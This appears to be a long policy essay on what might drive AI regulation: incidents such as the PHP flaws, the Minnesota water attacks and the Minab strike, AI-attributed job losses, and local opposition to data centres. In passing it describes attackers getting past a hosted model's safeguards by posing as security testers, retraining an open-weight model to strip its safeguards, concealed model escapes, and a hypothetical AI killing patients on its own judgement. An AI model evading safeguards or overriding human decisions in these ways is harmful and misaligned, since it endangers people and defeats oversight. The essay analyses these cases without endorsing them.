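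But the company would hold most of the evidence of an escape and would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Incident reporting therefore matters more than its low place on the ladder suggests, although reports made to officials may never reach the public. California plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it receives.

The nearest precedent for a market crash caused by AI agents is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Regulators at first mainly blamed one fund's large automated sale, and five years later prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash. By then exchanges had introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares. A crash caused by AI agents would probably lead to more rules of that kind for exchanges and brokers. Frontier developers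 would face new rules only if investigators found that many firms' agents had made the same mistake because they ran on the same model. Financial regulators could then treat the developer as a critical supplier, as European Union law already allows, but they would focus on the model's reliability in finance rather than on catastrophic risk in general.

A military error is the disaster least likely to lead to rules on frontier models. Armies keep the evidence secret, the dead are usually foreign, and commanders who have seen AI speed up their work want more of it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes. Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but it binds only the Pentagon's own officers, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

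Harm to children meets several of the conditions. Transcripts show what the chatbot wrote, there is a company to blame, and parents make persuasive witnesses. The public learns of these cases one family at a time, but they have already led to laws. In October 2025 California required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The companies that run the largest chatbots also build frontier models, so these laws bind them. But a company can comply by checking ages and filtering conversations, without changing how it trains its next model.

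### PHP, Minnesota and Minab

Three events from 2026 can be used to check this reasoning, but that is a small sample, and researchers can always find a condition that an event didn't meet once they know the outcome.

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The event was sudden and its effects were visible. AI was also clearly involved, because outside reviews by AI companies had drawn serious attention to the flaws. But AI had found the danger, so OpenAI could present the episode as a success. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

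That left the maintainers to take the blame. An audit had found signs of one flaw in 2024, but Greig describes how work on a fix stalled because the small team could not agree which remedy would do the least damage. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* notes that the project has one full-time employee. Quintin (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF, argued for funding open source software in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Tews (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used the incident in *The PHP Cyber Incident Shows that Congress Needs to Patch Its Own* to argue for renewing a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats before it lapsed on 11 December.

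The outcome might have been different if attackers had used AI to find the flaws first. International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026) reports that hackers were exploiting them by the end of October. Experts warned that AI was leaving organisations less time to install the fixes. But by then people already saw the story as one about defenders.

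The water attacks are a better test because they came only five days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 26 and 27 July, hackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’ at more than 30 local water*). In Braham, a town of fewer than 2,000 people, they shut down the treatment plant's controls, and officials asked residents to save water until the system came back hours later. Nine systems in Michigan then reported attacks, although the state said all of them kept running safely. Officials had warned that Iranian hackers were targeting such systems, but as of 1 August the FBI had named no culprit (Casey, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water*).

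Congress thus had two cyberattacks to consider in the same fortnight. The water attacks affected ordinary people more directly, but the frontier bills followed the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI had said its own models were responsible. After the Minnesota attack, the Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would bind water utilities but not AI developers. It would let the Environmental Protection Agency require utilities to fix their weaknesses and, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, would provide $300 million a year for upgrades. Klobuchar, whose state had suffered the attack, was by September also negotiating the Senate's bill on frontier developers, so she had no general objection to regulating them.

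Even the water bill is unlikely to pass. A security executive told TechRadar that he knew of nine earlier bills on the subject in this Congress and the last, of which five had died in committee and four were not moving. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes nearly two decades of resistance to mandatory standards. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant committee, called the attacks "frightening" but wanted to give utilities more resources. Michael Garcia, a former federal cybersecurity official, said the hackers had exploited gaps that experts had known how to close for decades. If he is right, a law on frontier models would do little to fix the problem.

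Evidence that AI was helping such hackers did arrive later. On 19 August federal agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the skill and time such attacks required. They asked operators to disconnect the controllers from the internet, install patches and monitor for intruders (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks on critical*). Any advisory to operators would include such steps, so they are little evidence of what officials thought of AI developers. But the warning came more than three weeks after the Minnesota attack, which gave people time to settle on Iran and poor security as the causes.

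The school stood in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in November that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

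The deaths were terrible, but almost no American voters were directly affected, and even the developer could not say whether its model had contributed. The available frontier bills were also a poor fit for the case. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk does not cover an officer approving a mistaken target on a computer's advice.

### The same attack with two different models

Suppose hackers give an AI model a list of water plants and leave it to attack them on its own. It shuts down treatment in one city for a week, and 60 people die. Investigators then trace the model. The versions of this scenario differ only in what they find.

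In one version, the hackers had paid for accounts with an American company that runs the model on its own servers. The company's records of every request show that the hackers got past its safeguards by posing as security testers. State attorneys general can subpoena those records, families can sue, and senators can ask the chief executive on television why nobody noticed. The proposed remedies would include outside tests of safeguards, identity checks on customers and a duty to report misuse. The FRONTIER Act already covers this event, because more than 50 people died and the model acted largely unsupervised. If the hackers had directed each step themselves, the bill's definition might not cover it.

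In the other version, the hackers had downloaded an open-weight model from a Chinese company and retrained it to remove its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer has no accounts to close and no request logs, and nobody can recall the copies. The Senate can't compel the company's chief executive to appear. Legislators would be more likely to propose sanctions, a ban on Chinese models in government and utilities, or money for cyber defence. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act could say, correctly, that American safety audits would not have saved anyone. Many would add that the country needed stronger models of its own.

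Real cases are less clear-cut than either version. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) describes what the security firm Recorded Future has found in about nine months of tracking an Iranian hacking group. The group appears to have set up a tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface, and computers probably linked to it had been in contact with servers hosting Claude. Researchers suspect the group or an affiliate of two waves of attacks on European industrial systems, but have not established whether AI played any part. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that politics was doing more than AI to increase such attacks.

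A capable attacker will avoid any service that monitors its users, so the most serious attacks are more likely to resemble the second version or remain unexplained. Attacks traceable to an American company's model will tend to come from careless people, who may do less damage.

A survey experiment could measure how much the model's origin matters. Researchers would describe the attack, randomly vary whether the model was American and hosted, Chinese and open-weight, or unknown, and ask respondents which laws they supported. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points reliably, they would need about 1,600 people for each version. They should also ask people to rank AI against other issues, and repeat the questions some weeks later.

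The two closest experiments described so far leave this question open. The Cambridge Analytica study by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of having a company to blame. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how much they expected AI to affect them personally and whether the effect would be good or bad, but they described no incident, and expecting to be harmed is different from reading about 60 deaths.

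### Whether anyone should wait for a disaster

Many people who work on AI risk think governments will act only after a disaster. Legislators find it much harder to justify costly rules based on a forecast than to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. Amodei has said that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Supporters of this view disagree about how many people a disaster would have to persuade. In an older forum thread, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one contributor objects to counting an event as a warning shot only if it changes the minds of half of all sceptics, since even Covid-19 would probably fail that test for pandemic risk. He expects many smaller failures, such as AI employees that embezzle money and then hide it, to persuade most people that there is a serious problem.

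Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is mistaken and rather callous. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* she argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided this would reduce suffering and cost. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty update. Relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether the patients should have been on life support.

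Minnesota fits her account well. People used the explanations they already had, which involved Iran and underfunded utilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, makes a related point in a remark quoted in the discussion of her essay. He says the United States came out of the pandemic more hostile to vaccines. He assumes the virus was synthetic, which remains unproven, but his point about the public's reaction doesn't depend on that.

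Elmore's argument is compatible with the condition that a warning shot be unexpected if people understand the danger in advance but don't expect to see it so soon. Elmore describes her own reaction to ChatGPT this way. She had studied linguistics and knew what it would imply if a machine learned to converse without hand-written rules of grammar, but she had not expected it yet. Campaigners can teach the general explanation without predicting a particular disaster, so the event can still surprise the people they have taught. As a campaigner, Elmore has an interest in concluding that campaigning is what matters, but the contrast Birkland found between earthquakes and hurricanes supports her.

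A third position, which gained ground after the July incident, is that no disaster is needed. Concern about AI has grown quickly in 2026 without one. On this view, people care but have not been paying attention, so smaller incidents and public statements by experts can be enough. Job losses could also create pressure without any accident. Its boldest claim is that most comparisons with past disasters are misleading, because politicians could survive an oil spill or a financial crisis, whereas a loss of control over AI could kill them too. Once they understand this, they should treat it as they would the threat of war. They could understand it before a disaster, just as governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one.

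The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because the governments that first understood the bomb responded by building it. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, after the public had become afraid of radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders. Polling is also discouraging, since even voters who expect extinction seldom make AI a priority.

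The evidence better supports the more modest claim that some rules can pass without a disaster, as the state laws and Europe's did. A federal power to block releases faces far more resistance. A visible failure of control at an American company would help supporters of that power most. Since they can't choose which disaster occurs, they can prepare by settling their proposal beforehand and pressing for reporting rules and investigators who could establish within days whether a model was responsible.

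## Job losses as a trigger

Most disasters hurt people in one place. A slump in office work would hurt people in nearly every congressional district, and they would notice it without an investigator's help. Many of those who expect a backlash against AI therefore expect unemployment to start it. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI causes job losses that people can see.
2. The workers who lose out blame AI.
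3. They turn that blame into votes or organisation.
4. Politicians answer with a law.
5. The law binds the developers of frontier models.

Most of the research bears on the first three. The fifth is probably the weakest.

### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than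 if it had kept pace (89 per cent of its starting level instead of 110), up from a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five has lost a job. Employers seem mainly to have hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and see no widespread displacement.

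Nobody has settled whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates when the Stanford team first reported it in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The team replies that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. The declines also occur where people use AI to automate tasks, and not where they use it as an aid, which interest rates alone would not explain. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But the gap shrinks when the team accounts for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

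The French evidence is similar but milder. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But employers were also ending fewer contracts, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. In a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais, French firms said they expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

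Canada shows how easily people could wrongly blame AI for unemployment. Young Canadians are having great trouble finding work, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was responsible, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier study from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the job market was weakest for teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the work.

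Voters are more likely to hear about layoffs than to read payroll studies. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. In May 2026, AI was the leading reason for the third month running (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*). In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure. The total for January to November was 142,393, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In the same months of 2025, the total was 54,694, less than 5 per cent of all announced cuts (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

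The rise in AI's share of job cuts exaggerates the increase in AI cuts, because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts through November, down 41 per cent on the year before, while hiring plans rose by 36 per cent. This year's AI cuts would be about 12 per cent of 2025's total. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble plans to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

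The announced AI job cuts are still small for a country with a labour force of about 170 million, and they are not yet visible in the unemployment rate. That rate was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Raising it by one percentage point within a year would take about eleven times as many AI job cuts as employers are announcing now, with none of those workers finding another job. The spread of the cuts across industries may matter more than their number. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for cuts.

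### Whom workers blame

Employers' explanations for job cuts are not reliable. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study from the French finance ministry, found that employers sometimes blame AI for dismissals they made for other reasons. A false explanation can still have political effects. If a company blames AI for cuts it made because sales were falling, its former workers may well blame AI too. The study also cites a survey in which 62 per cent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

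With earlier machines, the mistake usually went the other way. In a 2021 paper, the economists Massimo Anelli and Italo Colantone and the political scientist Piero Stanig studied how people voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, while factories were installing robots. Because a robot might already have pushed someone out of a better job, they used characteristics such as age and education to estimate which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots arrived. They then measured each person's vulnerability by how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. More vulnerable people were more likely to vote for the radical right. Those parties campaigned mainly on immigration and national identity, and the change in votes did not produce laws on robots.

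Nicole Wu, a political scientist, found something similar in American survey data from 2016. Workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favour of restricting immigration. *No Rage Against the Machines*, by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, reports three survey experiments in which she told American workers how automation affects jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

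AI may attract more direct blame than robots did. Office workers have often used the product that might replace them, whereas few factory workers could have named the company that made the robots. Heads of AI companies have also publicly predicted large job losses. But an unemployed programmer could instead blame offshoring, interest rates or visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, many of whom work in software, arguing that employers were using them to replace Americans. Politicians who would prefer not to regulate AI have good reason to encourage these other explanations.

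### Whether blame becomes votes

In a 2022 review of this research, the political scientists Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer concluded that workers in routine jobs had been the main losers from recent technology and disproportionately supported populist parties. They also concluded that digital technology had created a large group of winners, who supported the status quo. They found it less clear how a threat at work turns into a political demand, partly because people misjudge what is threatening them.

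In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether politicians could mobilise people over AI and automation. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned each to read one of three statements by an invented politician or no statement. The optimistic statement promised more jobs and support for AI. The pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two. Everyone could then sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

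Among people who had read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, goes further than these results, because a campaigner against AI would make the pessimistic statement, which did not measurably reduce willingness to sign.

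Other results in the study are more discouraging for campaigners. More than 40 per cent of the sample said they would sign a petition on the website, but only about 3 per cent did. The researchers interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views. Reading about job losses had also not made people more worried about their own jobs. But the interviews took place before most of the layoffs that employers have attributed to AI, and a speech by an invented politician is a weak test of how people would react to seeing a colleague lose her job.

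A more personal threat seems to have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and other researchers showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that fear about jobs leads to demands for rules on AI. Zhang's null result does not contradict it, because welfare, immigration and trade policies do not restrict the technology itself. However, Battiston and colleagues also cite work by Borwein and others, who found that candidates gained less from promising to protect workers against technology than against shocks such as offshoring. Politicians who want to win votes by defending workers may therefore gain more by campaigning on competition from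 China than on AI.

### Losing a job and fearing to lose it

People who have lost their jobs make a weak pressure group. In *Injury to Insult* (1979), Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba found that unemployed Americans suffered hardship but seldom acted on it politically. Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that they were also less likely to vote. Looking for work takes time and money, and the group keeps losing members as they find jobs.

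Many more people fear losing a job to AI than have lost one. American employers have attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI since 2023, whereas half of the adults in the June Ipsos poll feared such a loss in their own household. Even if polls inflate the fear, as Blue Rose's job-loss questions probably did, people who fear losing work to AI outnumber those who have lost it by hundreds to one. Those who are afraid also still have colleagues, incomes and something to defend. Kurer, who followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over several years, found that those who turned to right-wing populists were mostly people who had kept their routine jobs but felt their status slipping. Leicht likewise argues in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on the politics of AI from around mid-2025, that anxiety about job loss usually matters more than how many jobs are lost.

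The speed of job losses therefore matters mainly because it affects how many people become afraid at the same time, and what they are afraid of. If a bank dismisses 10,000 people in one day and says a model will do their work, people know when it happened and whom to blame, and the former employees can speak to the press together. A graduate who hears nothing back from 200 applications has no particular employer to blame, and can't tell whether the reason is AI, the economy or her CV. The Stanford and French studies suggest that her situation has been more common so far.

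Gradual job losses can still spread fear, but they don't give legislators a moment when they have to act. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) describe what the jobs website Glassdoor called "forever layoffs", small, steady cuts that frightened office workers but that most newspapers missed. The loss of American factory jobs is a discouraging precedent. Manufacturing lost more than five million jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly because of Chinese imports. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods arrived only in 2018, and President Trump imposed them under old statutes without a new law from Congress.

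Sudden job losses would get attention faster, but they could also weaken the case for strict rules. If AI layoffs came during a recession, governments would badly need investment, and AI companies are among the biggest investors. Voters would also be more likely to want jobs and income support than audits.

### Office workers in Democratic cities

The robots of the 1990s and 2000s mostly replaced factory workers, whereas AI threatens the jobs of university graduates, who vote more than other people, give more money to campaigns and are more likely to know someone in politics or the press. Journalists' own jobs are also at risk, so they are likely to cover the subject.

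But the workers with the clearest losses so far are aged 22 to 25, and people of that age vote less than any other adults. Older people in the same professions may gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment rising among experienced workers in occupations that depend heavily on knowledge gained through practice. A senior lawyer who needs fewer trainees has little reason to join a protest on their behalf. The trainees' parents might join, and parents of people in their twenties vote in large numbers. None of the experiments described here tested how parents would vote if their children could not find work, which seems a serious omission.

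Where the exposed workers live also makes a federal law harder to pass. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in which 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, although Democrats won fewer than one in five counties nationwide. The exposed counties include Manhattan and the Seattle area, whose representatives are mostly Democrats in safe seats who are already willing to criticise AI companies. A federal law will need Republican votes, and Leicht expects Republicans to find it easy to dismiss AI layoffs as a problem for "other people's jobs". Some Republican voters might even be pleased to see the layoffs.

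The issue may not stay so partisan, for two reasons. First, Arizona and Georgia, both swing states that Trump won in 2024, are also highly exposed. Second, exposure estimates cover what AI could do to jobs, mostly office jobs, and leave out machines such as driverless lorries. Republican leaders have sided with workers when automation threatened manual jobs. In December 2024, for example, President-elect Trump publicly backed dockworkers resisting automated port machinery. If AI began to replace lorry drivers, he and other Republicans would find it much harder to treat job losses as a problem for the other party's voters.

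### The laws that job losses would bring

Anger about jobs has forced a law on an unwilling president before. After years of factory closures, congressional Democrats wanted large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. In May 1988 President Reagan vetoed a trade bill that contained the requirement. Congress then passed the requirement as a separate bill, with more than two thirds of those voting in each chamber, and Reagan let it become law without his signature three months before an election. From January 2027 Democrats will again control Congress under a Republican president, so the precedent is unusually close. But the 1988 law required only notice, and employers could still close any factory they liked.

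People who worry about AI and jobs seem to want remedies of the same kind. The New Republic reports a poll of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group. At least 80 per cent wanted retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, notice before companies replace workers with it, and a tax on those companies to help pay for the programmes. The group wants these policies, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, none of these measures would make a frontier model safer, and the other laws that people propose in response to job losses mostly wouldn't either:

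| Response to job losses | Who would have to comply | Effect on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI layoffs | Large employers | None |
| Income support and retraining | Government agencies | None, unless AI companies pay for it |
| Tax on replacing workers | Employers | Less demand for AI at work |
| Tax on AI companies' revenue | Developers | Higher costs, but no safety duties |
| Limits on dismissal | Employers | Less demand for AI at work |
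| Slower development | Developers | Direct limits on what they may build |

Requiring employers to report AI layoffs is the mildest response and has the most bipartisan support. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI. It would also cover jobs they had chosen not to fill, which is sensible because reduced hiring seems to be AI's main effect on employment. Employers could evade the requirement by giving another reason for the cuts. New York added a checkbox about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and reportedly no employer ticked it for most of the following year.

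Taxes reach frontier developers only if they fall on the companies that sell AI, not on those that use it. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a levy on AI companies' revenue, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, supports taxing AI companies to pay for a jobs programme. Such a tax would be binding, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. It would also give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth.

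Limits on dismissal can apply to how employers make the decision or to their reasons for it, but neither kind changes how anyone trains or tests an AI model. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software when they decide whom to discipline or dismiss, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let a company replace its whole staff with AI as long as a person made the decision. Chinese arbitrators went further in a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, ruling that an employer could not lawfully dismiss a worker simply because AI had taken over his job.

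The remaining response, slower development, is the only one on the list that would itself limit frontier models, but it is also the hardest to justify by job losses alone. Companies could go on replacing workers for years as they learned to use models already on sale, so pausing the training of new ones might save few jobs in the short run.

### Help for safety rules, or a distraction

Supporters of safety rules have some reason to welcome anger about jobs anyway. It could make AI matter to voters who have cared more about grocery prices even when they expected AI to cause extinction. It could also change how legislators see the industry, since a senator who has already opposed AI companies over layoffs has less to lose by opposing them again. Besides their bill on layoffs, Hawley and Warner have each sponsored a bill on testing frontier models. Job losses and safety risks also have a common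 source, because improvements that let a model do an analyst's work tend to make it better at hacking. Leicht himself accepts that advocates could use Democrats' worries about jobs as a starting point for safety policy.

Leicht nevertheless thinks it would be a mistake to count on job losses to produce support for strong regulation. Both parties will need an answer on jobs, but regulating AI is only one possible answer, and few measures against AI would protect workers. Republicans have a particular interest in keeping voters from concluding that job losses call for regulation, because they preside over the AI boom and depend on an alliance with technology executives. Leicht expects them to argue that the country is trading office jobs for better blue-collar jobs building AI infrastructure, which fits what they already say about tariffs and manufacturing.

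The history of trade policy supports him. In 1962 President Kennedy wanted authority to cut tariffs, and Congress granted it in a law that also created aid and retraining for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The aid helped win over unions, and trade kept growing. AI companies would probably welcome a similar bargain, in which the government looks after displaced workers and development continues. Legislators also have limited time for AI, and a retraining fund lets them tell voters they have acted.

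Job losses are therefore more likely to produce safety rules if one bill combines those rules with help for workers, for example by making frontier developers pay for retraining and submit to outside audits. Otherwise, politicians can easily respond to job losses without addressing the safety of frontier models. A Democrat from Manhattan can offer anxious constituents a retraining fund, and a Republican from Ohio can offer construction jobs at a data centre.

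## Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans decided 41 local contests about data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. They won all 21 contests in Ohio, where a politician may now lose votes by promising data centre jobs. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, so this opposition can directly obstruct frontier developers. It is much less certain that it could also lead to rules on the models themselves.

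### Why a building gets people to meetings

Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. This usually favours companies, but in a dispute over a building it can favour the neighbours. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 500 nearby households $10,000 in noise and lower house prices. Each household would have good reason to spend many evenings at town hall meetings, and the group is small enough for neighbours to notice who doesn't take part. In Wilson's terms this is interest-group politics, because both sides have a lot at stake and organise.

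The dispute extends beyond a data centre's neighbours because utilities often spread the cost of new power lines over all their customers. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," a resident named Lorraine McAvoy told local media (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A large customer can instead lower other people's bills if it pays enough towards the existing network. But few residents can check the terms of the deal, and some developers make local officials sign non-disclosure agreements.

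Opponents of a proposed data centre can also petition a local council that has the power to refuse it, and a few hundred votes may be enough to remove the council's members. Voters who fear superintelligence can write to a senator, but that senator has many other issues to deal with.

Some of the hostility goes beyond cost and noise. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said people in his focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. When his staff explained that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants answered that those services already worked fine. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, who found voters angry that the world was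 changing faster and slipping out of their control. These recollections from a webinar don't establish how common each complaint is, but they suggest that some people see data centres as a symbol of AI in general.

### How opponents stop a project

A developer usually needs suitably zoned land, permits, a power connection and often a tax break. Opponents can intervene at each stage.

- **Zoning.** A local zoning code lists what owners may build in each district. If the code doesn't allow a data centre on the site, the developer must ask the council to rezone the land, normally after a public hearing. Opponents can persuade the council to refuse, or to remove data centres from the list of permitted uses.
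- **Moratoria.** A council or state stops issuing permits for a fixed period, or until it has written new rules. This buys time, and some developers will leave rather than wait. By September, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, governments were adopting such pauses before anyone had proposed a project.
- **Utility tariffs.** State regulators approve what utilities charge. They can put very large customers in a separate class and make them pay for the lines and power stations they need, even if they later use less electricity than they reserved.
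- **Tax terms.** Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Legislators can repeal the exemption or attach conditions to it.
- **Ballot measures.** In many places residents can collect signatures to propose a local law, or to make the council put its own decision to a vote.

New York has combined several of these. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year. According to her office's press release on WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, the state will also write rules to protect electricity customers, help localities get payments from developers and seek to repeal the sales-tax exemptions.

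### The scale of the opposition

Trackers disagree about how much opponents have stopped, mainly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a research project on the industry's political risks, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports at least $156 billion of projects blocked or delayed in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

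Heatmap News (2026), in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, puts cancellations at $260 billion for the first nine months of the year, half of it between July and September, counting only those that followed sustained local opposition. About half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports a much shorter list from Relae, a climate company, which found 16 cancellations caused by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, values the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same period.

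The dollar figures could be too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. They could also overstate the damage to the industry, because a developer who abandons one site may build on another. The safest conclusion is that opponents now stop a substantial share of the projects they fight, and that they stopped more in 2026 than in 2025.

State legislatures have found it harder to act than local governments have. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Built In, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*). In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for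 sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul's order set the threshold at 50 megawatts, so it covers fewer projects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

Legislators have had more success with milder bills. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026) counts 30 new data centre laws in 16 states during the 2026 sessions. Besides moratoria, that year's bills mainly dealt with energy and water costs and tax incentives.

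Texas provides the best evidence that voters changed a politician's behaviour. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called his state "the epicenter of AI development". Ten months later he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no more permits for data centres until their developers had completed audits of their power and water use. Between these two statements, a University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters found that 57 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community and 30 per cent supported one. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, also describes a pledge by Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, to stop new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents.

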